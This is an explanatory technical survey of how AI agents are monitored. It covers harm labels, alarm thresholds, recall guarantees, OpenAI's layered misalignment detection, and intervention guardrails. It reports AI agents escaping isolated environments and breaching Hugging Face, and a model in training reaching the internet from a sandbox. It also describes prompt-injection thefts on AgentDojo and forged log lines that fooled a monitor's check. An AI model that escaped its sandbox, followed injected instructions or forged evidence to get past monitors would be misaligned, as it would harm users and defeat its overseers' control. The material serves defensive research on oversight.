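The monitor in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* learns from the first uncorrected error in a run, which a language model chose after reading the whole run. In 80% of 150 failed runs, the model's choice was within one step of a person's. When the model labelled a sample of 150 runs three times, its choices differed by 1.75 steps on average. The resulting labels for prefixes (the run up to a given step) agreed about 90% of the time in both tests, because small shifts in the chosen step leave most prefixes on the same side of it.

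With these labels, the monitor stopped about 28% of successful runs at a threshold of 0.5. When trained on final outcomes instead, it stopped 87% to 93% of them. Part of this difference probably comes from the threshold, as with the copied labels in the TRACES experiment. Marking the failure as starting later leaves fewer positive labels, which lowers all the scores. A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each kind of label so that both stop the same share of successful runs. With false stops limited to 20%, the best versions trained on the chosen step caught about 44% of failures between that step and the end of the run.

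The score also differs from prefix risk because it estimates whether an uncorrected error has already happened. The correct score at the password is 0.1 if the judge places the error at line 4 in the maintenance runs that end in deletion, and 0 if it places the error at line 5. Both placements are defensible, but the score gives a warning only with the first.

### What the log leaves out

A reviewer can tell whether somebody approved a payment only if the log records approvals. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of approvals in published collections of agent runs. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for a kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money, and applied them to recorded runs without rerunning an agent.

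On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70% of 1,931 successful attacks but also 29% of 123 runs without an attack. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs examined contains an approval, because the user sends one message at the start of each run and cannot reply to what the agent proposes. The rules therefore flagged every risky action. None of the three main collections records real times, so it would be impossible to check a rule that an approval must be less than a day old.

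These gaps are avoidable. In τ-bench, where agents talk to simulated customers, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

Better evidence also made the rules more precise. In both an honest payment and a theft, the agent can make the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The two differ in whether the recipient appears in the past transactions or only in the text of an email. A rule that checks this reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%.

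However, an attacker can put false evidence into the log. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed the check. They stopped this particular trick, without losing any detections, by accepting a recipient only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. A human reviewer who believed the planted line would also label a theft as an ordinary payment. Gaps and forgeries in a log therefore lower the monitor's observability ceiling and corrupt the labels it learns from.

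### Harm that has not appeared yet

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. Someone labelling the run in early July, based on the harms known then, would presumably have marked it safe.

Suppose people notice only half of the maintenance agent's deletions within a month. An operator who labels the runs after a month counts 10 harms instead of 20, and the credential's estimated risk falls to 0.05. The earlier formula gives the same result with *m* at 0.5 and *f* at 0. If the operator knows from older runs how long people take to notice, they can divide the estimate by the share noticed so far, which corrects it on average. Waiting longer to label is more reliable but leaves the monitor without recent data.

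TD can make some use of recent runs before their outcomes are known. The operator trains on every step except the last, whose target depends on the outcome. These runs already show how often each task leads to a stray credential, and older runs show how often the credential leads to deletion. If somebody stopped a run, waiting won't reveal the harm it might have caused.

### Second opinions, soft labels and written rules

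Having a second reviewer check the positive labels is the way to fix random mistakes with the least work. The second reviewer reads 70 runs instead of 10,000, and if the two reviewers err independently, almost all of the 50 false labels disappear. But if 25 of the 50 mislabelled runs look harmful to anyone who doesn't know that the owner gave permission, both reviewers will mark them as harmful, and 25 of the remaining 45 positive labels, or 56%, will still be wrong. Language models may also make the same mistakes as each other. In tests by Shen and colleagues, two GPT-6 models identified the same step or gave the same "no mistake" verdict in 52 of 57 runs, so the second model added very little.

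Soft labels let reviewers express doubt. A run that three of ten reviewers consider harmful gets a label of 0.3, which TD can use as the target for the last step. When harm is rare, even small soft labels can add up to a large share of the labelled harm. Giving 0.05 to each of 1,000 unclear runs adds as much as wrongly labelling 50 runs harmful, so the operator has to check the numbers against cases that were later resolved. Confidence expressed in words is even harder to use. The language model that labelled failures for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* rated its confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for 2, but we can't tell from these ratings how often a "medium" label is right.

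Reviewers can also leave a run undecided. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts marked the labels they were unsure of and settled them by discussion. When discussion doesn't settle a label, TD can still learn from the earlier steps of the run, as it does when the outcome is pending. Discarding undecided runs could make the estimated risk too low, because they may be harmful more often than the rest. If reviewers discarded 10 of the 20 deletions because nobody could establish whether the owner had agreed, the credential's estimated risk would fall from 0.1 to 10/190, or about 0.05. In a test, the operator should calculate the results twice, counting undecided runs first as safe and then as harmful. The Snowflake review does this and gives a range of 3.4% to 8.0%.

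The best way to prevent doubts about permission is to write down in advance what counts as permission. The maintenance agent's operator could require the agent to use only credentials issued for its ticket, and to have the owner's approval on the ticket before deleting production data. The action in line 5 would then be a violation unless the ticket showed that approval, and approval by phone would not count. The drawback is that some labels will mark violations that caused no loss, so it is safer to record violations and deletions separately.

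The log also has to contain the information needed to apply the rules. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each action, including its time, the approval it relies on, and the state of the system before and after. But the approval field will stay empty if the agent is never required to ask for approval.

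## Turning scores into alarms

An operator with a good danger score and reliable labels still has to choose the score at which to alert a person or stop the agent. That threshold has to account for how rare harm is and how often the monitor checks.

### Precision at a 1% false-alarm rate

Suppose a monitor of the maintenance agent catches 90% of harmful runs and raises an alarm on 1% of safe ones. The 10,000 logged runs then produce 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so precision is about 15%. If a share π of runs is harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

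$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 20 deletions would raise precision only to about 17%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.18%, or 18 false alarms in the whole log.

### Fifty checks in one run

The false-alarm rate counts runs, but most monitors compute a score at every step. If a run has 50 steps, each check wrongly flags 1% of safe prefixes and the checks are independent, the share of safe runs with at least one alarm is

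$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

That would mean about 3,940 false alarms in the maintenance log.

Real checks overlap, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. If the same 1% of runs trips every check, the total stays at 1%. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue. Together they let 98% continue if they stop the same runs, and 96% if they stop different ones. The error rate of a run therefore can't be calculated from the error rates of its individual checks alone.

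An operator could keep false alarms to at most 1% of safe runs by allowing each of the 50 checks a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. This works however the checks overlap, but it is stricter than necessary when they often raise false alarms in the same runs. It is usually better to take the highest score from each safe run, which already accounts for the number of checks, and choose a threshold that only 1% of these scores exceed.

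### When a review pays for itself

Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what alarms and harms cost. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *H* the cost of the harm and *s* the share of that cost that a review averts on average. Without a review, the expected loss from prefix *h* is *V*(*h*)*H*. With one, it is *c* + (1 − *s*)*V*(*h*)*H*. The review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which gives

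$$V(h) > \frac{c}{sH}$$

If a review costs 5 dollars, a deletion costs 1,000 dollars and a review averts 80% of the loss, the threshold is 5/800, or 0.00625. The maintenance agent's risk is 0.002 at the start and 0.1 once it holds the credential, so the operator should review only the runs in which it holds the credential. The log has 200 such runs, and reviewing them would cost 1,000 dollars and avert 16,000 dollars in losses. Reviewing all 10,000 runs would cost 50,000 dollars.

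The threshold also sets a minimum for precision, since precision is the average risk of the flagged runs. The monitor with 15% precision easily passes. Its 118 reviews cost about 590 dollars and avert 14,400 dollars of harm. The monitor with 50 independent checks would have a precision of only 0.5% even if it caught every deletion, so it fails to reach the required 0.625%. Its reviews would cost about 19,800 dollars and avert 16,000 dollars of harm. When reviews are cheap, low precision is less of a problem than it looks. However, a reviewer who sees five false alarms for every real one may start to skim, which would lower *s*.

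The rule compares reviewing now only with never reviewing, so it ignores the option of reviewing later. If a deletion cost 10,000 dollars, the threshold would drop to 0.000625, and an operator following the rule would review every run at the start. Waiting for the credential would still be far better, because it takes one review instead of fifty and gives the reviewer something to look at. The rule also works only with real probabilities, so an operator who trained the monitor on resampled data has to correct its scores first.

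### How often a correct score can be high

If the score is a correct prefix risk, then among runs that start with risk *v*, at most a share *v*/*a* can ever reach a risk of *a*, regardless of the number of checks.

The proof only requires counting. Let *R* be the share of runs that reach *a*, and look at each of them at the first prefix where it does. The score is correct there, so at least a share *a* of these runs will end in harm. They contribute harmful runs amounting to at least *aR* of all runs. But harmful runs make up only *v* of all runs, so

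$$aR \le v \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \le \frac{v}{a}$$

With *v* at 0.002 and *a* at 0.1, at most 2% of runs can reach the threshold, however many times the monitor checks, by Ville's inequality. Exactly 2% of the maintenance agent's runs reach it, because all its deletions pass through the credential and the risk there is exactly 0.1. At most 90% of the runs that reach the threshold (1 − *a*) can end safely, so false alarms occur on no more than 1.8% of all runs.

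The bound requires the score to be calibrated when it first crosses the threshold. The true prefix risk always is, but a score calibrated only on average over all prefixes may not be. An operator can use the bound to test a monitor without labelling the runs that cross the threshold. If harm occurs in 1 run in 500 and 10% of runs reach a score of 0.1, the score is too high somewhere. Passing the test proves much less, because a constant score of 0.002 would also pass.

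### Bands calibrated on safe runs

Many danger scores aren't probabilities, so the cost rule and the *v*/*a* bound don't apply to them directly. The operator can still control false alarms with a conformal band, an upper limit on the score that may change from step to step. The operator needs only safe runs to build the band.

The operator first uses some of the safe runs to find the average score *m*<sub>t</sub> and the typical spread *d*<sub>t</sub> at each step *t*. For each of *n* other safe runs, the operator then records how far the score *S* rose above the average at its worst moment:

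$$D_i = \max_t \frac{S_{i,t} - m_t}{d_t}$$

Let α be the acceptable false-alarm rate. The operator sorts the *n* values and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this value is *q*, the monitor raises an alarm whenever

$$S_t > m_t + q\,d_t$$

A new safe run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ordering, so the chance that it leaves the band at any point in the run is at most α. A limit that varies over time is useful for scores such as those of TRACES, which tend to rise late in a run even when the danger stays the same. Setting α to 1% requires at least 99 safe runs for the second stage.

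The guarantee on false alarms would hold even if the score were a random number, so it can't limit misses. Suppose the maintenance agent's scores are correct and the band has the same height at every step. Of the safe runs, 1.8% reach 0.1 and the rest never exceed 0.002. With a 2% target, the band sits at 0.002, so every credential raises an alarm and the operator gets a warning before every deletion. With a 1% target, the band has to sit at 0.1. A credential no longer exceeds it, so the first alarm comes at the deletion itself, although both bands meet their false-alarm targets.

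The guarantee also holds only on average across safe runs. Long runs or runs of unusual tasks may set off many more false alarms than the target, while ordinary runs set off fewer.

### How many failures a recall guarantee needs

To limit misses, the operator has to calibrate on harmful runs. The most cautious useful threshold is the lowest peak score among *n* labelled failures, counting only scores from before the harm occurs. The peak score of a new failure of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks, so it falls below the threshold, and the alarm misses it, with probability 1/(*n* + 1).

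For 95% recall, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires at least 19 labelled failures. With 18, the probability is 5.3%, and only raising an alarm on every run guarantees 95% recall. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it does require future failures to resemble the labelled ones. The conformal formula that Ruan and colleagues give for successful runs also yields 19 when applied to failures.

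The maintenance agent's 20 deletions are therefore just enough, provided the operator hasn't used them to train the monitor. But the 95% is an average over all the sets of failures the operator might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a threshold with much lower recall. To be 95% confident that the recall of one particular threshold is at least ρ, the operator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \rho}$$

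failures, and the threshold must catch all of them. Ruan and colleagues use this formula to certify how many successful runs their system leaves alone. For failures of the maintenance agent it gives:

| Recall | Failures needed on average | Failures needed for 95% confidence | Maintenance runs for that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 14,500 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 29,500 |
| 98% | 49 | 149 | 74,500 |
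| 99% | 99 | 299 | 149,500 |

At this level of confidence, 20 deletions can support a recall of at most 86%.

A recall guarantee can also cause many false alarms, because the threshold must be low enough to catch the least suspicious failure. If one of the 20 deletions came from a run that had looked ordinary until then, the threshold would drop to 0.002, and every run would raise an alarm.

### Stopping runs that look doomed

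Two recent systems apply this kind of guarantee to language-model agents. Both try to save compute by stopping runs that are unlikely to succeed, so their results are about task failure rather than harm.

The system in *Doomed from the Start* can stop an agent after any of its first six rounds. It uses linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in one of the agent's hidden layers. Each round has its own threshold and its own probe, trained to predict whether the run will fail. Ruan and colleagues define recall as the share of successful runs that pass all six checks, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate as defined here. A 90% recall target therefore allows false alarms on 10% of successful runs.

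To divide this allowance among the six rounds, they considered six strictness levels for each round and tried all 46,656 combinations on validation runs. They picked the combination that saved the most computing among those that kept two percentage points more of the successful runs than the target required.

The tests used three small models in two environments, with 800 runs for each pairing. In TextCraft the agent makes items by following recipes in a text game, and in WebShop it looks for a product and buys it. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved when the system could stop 10% of successful runs:

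| Environment and model | Equal strictness in all rounds | Best single round | Searched combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.3% | 40.1% | 60.2% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 5.9% | 29.9% | 47.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 19.2% | 35.9% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 2.8% | 24.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 8.3% | 54.9% |

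Much of the difference comes from when the evidence appears. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe's AUC was 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third, so allowing false alarms in the first round brought very little benefit. When the false-alarm allowance was cut to 5%, the best savings fell to 45% on TextCraft and 41.5% on WebShop.

Ruan and colleagues also tried scoring runs by behaviour alone. With a 5% allowance, this saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the probe. But their behavioural score used only simple measurements, such as the number of tokens and whether words like "error" appeared, so we can infer little from the comparison about monitors that read what the agent wrote.

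When no combination meets the target, the system stops nothing. That default is sensible if the worst outcome is wasted computing, but a harm monitor with the same default would leave the agent unwatched when there was too little data to calibrate the monitor.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, let evidence build up over the run. Their monitor works like a gambler who starts with a balance of 1 and bets at every step that a learned warning rule will apply. With *X*<sub>t</sub> equal to 1 if the rule applies at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't, each step multiplies the balance by

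$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}}$$

where λ is the size of the bet and *p*<sub>0</sub> a reference rate. If the rule applies with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> or less at every step of a successful run, the average balance over successful runs never rises above 1. The same counting as in the *v*/*a* bound, with *v* at 1 and *a* at 100, then shows that at most 1% of successful runs can reach a balance of 100. The monitor stops the run at that point.

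Chen and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, with a coding agent that runs on the small model Ministral 3 8B. From 180 runs, the monitor learned seven combinations of conditions, drawn from 5,356 candidates that involved repeated failed actions, tool errors, and how much the agent had edited and tested. The other 120 runs served as the test:

| | Stopped | Left running |
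|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have failed | 29 | 69 |
| Runs that would have succeeded | 3 | 19 |

Stopping these runs saved 34.46% of the tokens. Among the runs that finished, the success rate rose from 18.33% to 21.59%, but the number of solved problems fell from 22 to 19. Using the saved tokens elsewhere, such as on second attempts, might more than make up for the lost solutions, though the experiment didn't test that.

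The false-alarm rate was 3 in 22, or 13.6%. This is above the promised 1%, but that figure covers only the betting. Chen and colleagues also let up to 10% of the successful training runs exceed the limit on how often the rule applies. With only 22 successes in the test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

Betting also takes time. With the settings in this test, a step where the rule applies raises the balance by about 6.5%, and any other step cuts it by about 23%. The balance therefore can't reach 100 before step 73. That is acceptable for an agent that may run for 500 steps and waste tokens on all of them, but far too slow for the maintenance agent, which can delete data on line 5.

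Even a faster version of either system probably wouldn't stop that agent at the right moment, because the stray password makes the task more likely to succeed. An operator could keep the statistical methods and retrain the scores on harm, but the savings reported here don't show how many deletions such a monitor would catch.

### OpenAI's four layers

Reading every step with a large model is expensive, and reading only what a cheap model flags means relying on the cheap model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a compromise with four layers that come before any human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what each one examines:

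| Layer | Method | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the agent's internal activity |
| 1 | Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | Investigating agent | Available transcripts from the whole task, plus code it runs in isolation |
| 3 | Automated investigation | The transcript compared with network logs, system telemetry and past incidents |

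OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. Layer 3 covers sensitive work such as evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs. Elsewhere, the investigating agent can alert people directly. OpenAI runs separate security investigators, which look for incidents that need a response, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying.

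Adding a second layer of review can remove most false alarms. Suppose the 118 alarms from the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate go to a reviewer that confirms 90% of harmful runs and wrongly confirms 5% of safe ones. If the two make unrelated mistakes, about 16 harmful and 5 safe runs remain, and precision rises from 15% to 76%. Overall recall drops to 81%, because both the monitor and the reviewer must flag a harmful run before it reaches a person. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes on safe runs as the monitor, precision improves less.

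### Counting what the first layer misses

Reviewing alarms gives an estimate of precision but not of recall. Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions had the same weakness. OpenAI therefore sends its reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic that its probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

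Each harmful run in such a sample stands for 20, since every passed run has a 1 in 20 chance of selection. If the first layer caught *C* harmful runs and the sample contains *m* more, the estimated recall is

$$\hat r = \frac{C}{C + m/0.05}$$

For the maintenance agent, this estimate would be almost useless at first. A first layer with 90% recall misses 2 of the 20 deletions and passes 9,882 runs, and the sample contains about 494 of them. About 90% of the time, the sample would include neither missed deletion, so the estimated recall would be 100%. But a sample with no deletions is compatible with as many as 58 missed deletions, which would put recall at only 24%. If the sample included one of the two, the estimate would fall to 47%.

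The method works much better at the scale of a large AI company. In a million runs with the same rates, the first layer would miss 200 harms and the sample would contain about 10 of them. With typical sampling error, the estimated recall would fall between about 87% and 93%. An operator with fewer runs could improve the odds of finding missed harms by sampling more heavily just below the alarm threshold. If both missed deletions were among the 1,000 highest-scoring runs that passed, reading 400 of those runs at random would give each deletion a 40% chance of being found. Each one found would represent 2.5 runs instead of 20.

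The estimate of missed harm counts only the harms that the reviewer recognises. If the reviewer overlooks half of the missed deletions it reads, the estimate will be half as large as it should be. Misbehaviour that neither the probes nor the reviewer can detect never enters the estimate, however large the sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

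Frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The 5% sample doesn't apply to this traffic, so any estimate of misses has to come from other checks. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors.

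### Lead time

An alarm's lead time, the interval between the alarm and the harm, has to be longer than the time someone needs to respond. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. For frontier reinforcement learning and Codex, the reviewer model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With checks 30 minutes apart, a dangerous step just after a check could go unseen by people for 45 minutes.

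That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI's reconstruction is right. When the company replayed the recorded behaviour through its current system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to this incident, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. In July, the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't switched on for the evaluations in which the attack began.

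A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The alarm came after the escape, so it gave no lead time for that harm, but it may have given plenty for anything the model might have done next.

The maintenance agent leaves much less time to respond. It reads the password on line 4 and can delete the snapshots seconds later, so a message to an engineer arrives too late even if the alarm precedes the harm. Steps are therefore a poor unit for lead time, as are the shares of a run reported in PrefixGuard's tests. An operator who needs 15 minutes to respond should count a harm as caught only if the alarm came at least 15 minutes before it. Lowering the threshold can make alarms come earlier, but more runs may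 then reach it. The *v*/*a* bound limits this increase. If the score is correct, halving the threshold at most doubles the maximum share of runs that reach it.

A shorter lead time also raises the threshold in the cost rule, because a late review averts less harm. Suppose the deletion comes more than 15 minutes after the credential in only a quarter of the harmful runs. The share averted falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the threshold rises from 0.00625 to 0.025. The risk after a credential is 0.1, which still justifies an alarm, but the 200 reviews now avert the equivalent of 4 deletions instead of 16.

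The remedy is to stop the agent first and review it afterwards. Some of OpenAI's critical alerts pause the affected work automatically, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and sandboxing alongside monitoring. In external use, where OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers, the system can pause a conversation and leave the decision to the user. For the maintenance agent, pausing every run at the credential would prevent the other 12 deletions, which would cost 12,000 dollars, but it would also hold up 200 runs, 180 of them safe. Pausing saves money as long as each pause costs less than 60 dollars.

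## Whether an intervention helps, and what it does to the estimates

Pausing the maintenance agent at the credential prevents deletions because somebody can still take the credential away. A danger score estimates the chance of harm if the agent carries on. An operator deciding whether to step in also needs to know how much stepping in would lower that chance, which the score doesn't show.

### Equal scores that call for different responses

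Suppose that in another run the agent has sent a deletion request to a storage service that rejects nine in ten such requests but can't cancel one once it is sent. The prefix risk is 0.1, the same as for an agent that holds the stray credential. Revoking the credential removes the danger in the original case, but it can't stop a request that has already been sent, so the operator can only prepare for the possible loss.

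The least achievable risk separates the two cases. With *u* ranging over every course of action still open to the agent or the operator, it is

$$V_{\min}(h) = \min_{u} P(Y = 1 \mid h, u)$$

| Prefix | Risk if the agent carries on | Least achievable risk | Avoidable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a run | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Agent holds the credential | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Request sent, can't be cancelled | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
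| Deletion under way | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cost rule for reviews assumed that a review averts a share *s* of the loss. Even with the best response, *s* can't exceed 1 − *V*<sub>min</sub>/*V*. That limit is 1 at the credential, where the whole loss can be averted, and 0 once the request has gone out.

A state is irrecoverable if no harm has happened yet but every available action leads to it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop, even if it brakes at once. They assume that harm always follows within a fixed number of steps after a state becomes irrecoverable, so a planner with a perfect model only has to look that far ahead to avoid harm. For a car, this is the time it takes to brake to a stop. Software has no such limit, since a wrong retention setting might destroy a backup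 months later. But the operator can make some of these states recoverable, for example by having the storage service keep deleted snapshots for a week so that somebody can undo the deletion.

Reinforcement learning researchers have built these ideas into agents. According to Thomas and colleagues, Srinivasan and colleagues' *Learning to be Safe* (2020) used its safety critic to reject actions with too high a risk. A related method, Recovery RL, also trains a separate policy that takes over when the critic predicts danger. Fatemi and colleagues (2021) searched the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis for "dead-ends", conditions from which a patient will die whatever the treatment. Whether a condition is a dead-end depends on the best treatment available, while a critic trained on an agent's own behaviour estimates the risk if the agent continues to behave that way.

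### Learning what an intervention changes

An operator could train a monitor on the benefit of stepping in rather than on the risk of carrying on. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention as

$$\tau(h) = Q_{\text{intervene}}(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

where each *Q* is the expected result of that choice, less its costs. Ordinary logs can't supply this difference because they show only what followed the action somebody took. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed agents to a chosen step and tried every option from there. The agents were small language models doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator, and the options were to continue, to hand over to an expert or to quit.

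Among prefixes with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%, and the two kinds were mixed all along the scale. No threshold on the score can separate them, and neither can better calibration, because it rescales the scores without reordering them. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated a confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on it did not improve.

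With the same inputs and the same kind of model, training on the result of the intervention instead of on failure cut the average loss, relative to the best choice for each prefix, from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over whenever the monitor asked for help. A monitor based on intervention results handed over fewer tasks than one based on failure scores (35% versus 48%), and a higher share succeeded (45% versus 37%).

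Having the same model check its own answer produced small gains on two sets of reasoning questions. All these failures were also task failures. Labels for harm would have to come from a copy of the system in which the agent can do damage safely.

### The safety Bellman equation

Trying every option from every prefix takes a lot of computation. Control engineers can instead learn the value of the best available path step by step, much as TD learning does for the agent's usual path. They start with a margin ℓ, which measures how far a state is from failure. It is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

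A path is only as safe as its worst point, so the safety value of a situation *z* is the worst point on the best path from there:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 1}\, \ell(s_t)$$

where π is a policy and *s*<sub>t</sub> the state *t* steps later. Suppose braking gives a car margins of 6, 2 and 1 metres over the next three steps, while swerving gives 8, 3 and −1. Swerving looks better on the next step, and even on average, but it ends in a collision. The values are 1 for braking and −1 for swerving.

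The worst point on a path is either the next margin or the worst point after that, whichever is lower. Later choices can't change the next margin, so the best plan combines the best next action with the best path from wherever it leads:

$$V(z) = \max_{a}\, \min\{\,\ell(s'),\, V(z')\,\}$$

This is the safety Bellman equation, where *s′* and *z′* are the next state and situation. If chance affects the next step, the equation averages over the possible values of *V*(*z′*).

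When outcomes don't depend on chance, a negative value means that the situation is irrecoverable. Chance complicates this when the margin isn't graded. For deleted data, the natural margin is 1 while the data exists and −1 afterwards, and the value becomes 1 − 2*V*<sub>min</sub>. The request that can't be cancelled then has a value of 0.8. A guardrail that blocks only actions with values of 0 or less would let the agent send it, because a value of 0 corresponds to a least achievable risk of 50%. An operator worried about rare harm would need a threshold close to 1.

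The equation also has too many solutions. For a car parked 5 metres from a wall forever, it reduces to *V* = min(5, *V*). The correct value of 5 satisfies this, but so does 1 or −3, and a network that starts with a wrong guess may keep it. The time-discounted form removes the false solutions. With *Q*(*z*, *a*) for the value of taking action *a* first, it is

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\{\,\ell(s'),\, \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\,\}$$

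For the parked car, a γ of 0.99 changes a guess of 1 to 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, and repeated updates move it towards 5.

Here too, discounting gives less weight to distant harm. If the margin is 1 or −1 and harm is certain to happen *K* steps from now, the value is 1 − 2γ<sup>*K*−1</sup>. With γ at 0.95, this is positive whenever the harm is 15 or more steps away, so a situation that is certain to end in harm looks safe.

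### A guardrail that takes over

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a language model on the discounted equation. They object that most guardrails only refuse actions, which is no protection when a car is already heading for an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, reads a text description of the situation and estimates *Q* for the agent's proposed action. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes an action of its own.

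ReGuard is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. Pandya and colleagues trained it with double deep Q-learning, a refinement of the deep Q-networks that Lipton and colleagues used. It learned from outcomes in a simulator, such as collisions, so nobody had to label any text as dangerous. ReGuard can guard other agents without access to their weights.

The tests used three simulated environments:

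- **Driving.** A model steers a car past obstacles by choosing among three steering commands. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.
- **Shopping.** An agent has to bring a shopping cart under a budget of 50 dollars before checkout, and it has time to remove only five items.
- **Advising a driver.** The model writes advice in full sentences to a simulated human, played by another language model, who does the steering.

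In the first driving test, each system chose every steering command itself:

| System | Training | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that sees exact positions | Long-term outcomes | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step model, ideal labels | Single actions, judged by the guardrail above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | Long-term outcomes, text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step model, realistic labels | Single actions, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
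| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | None for this task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | None for this task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Three other untrained models reached the goal in 22% to 23% of runs. The performance of the two one-step models depended heavily on their labels. Labels that already accounted for the long-term outcome produced a good driver, but the language model used as the judge couldn't supply them.

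ReGuard is better at steering than at predicting when its steering will fail. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to recover.

Pandya and colleagues then had ReGuard monitor three other language models and intervene only when necessary. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it predicted a collision, and no more cars reached the goal than without it. ReGuard got the most cars to the goal with all three models. Having another model take over driving after LlamaGuard's alarms hardly helped, even when that was the good one-step model, because the alarms came when a collision was one step away and often unavoidable. A monitor therefore has to learn which situations its own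 fallback can still recover from.

The other two environments give weaker evidence. ReGuard kept 7 of 8 shopping carts within budget, but so did GPT-4o without any training, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model kept 5. In the driving environment, ReGuard gave advice only when needed and raised the share of successful drives from 45% to 64%. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the share rose from 26% to 42%. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering command in these drives, so they tested whether it could persuade the driver.

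The method needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack one. The maintenance agent's operator would need a copy of the servers in which the agent could delete data thousands of times. The benefit might also be smaller, because stopping is usually safe for a maintenance agent, although stopping it halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable.

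### When acting on alarms makes things worse

An intervention can also spoil a run that would have ended well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that predicted task failure with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of a set of research questions correctly without the intervention and less than 39% with any version of it. Two other agents did the same or worse with the intervention. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the intervention raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

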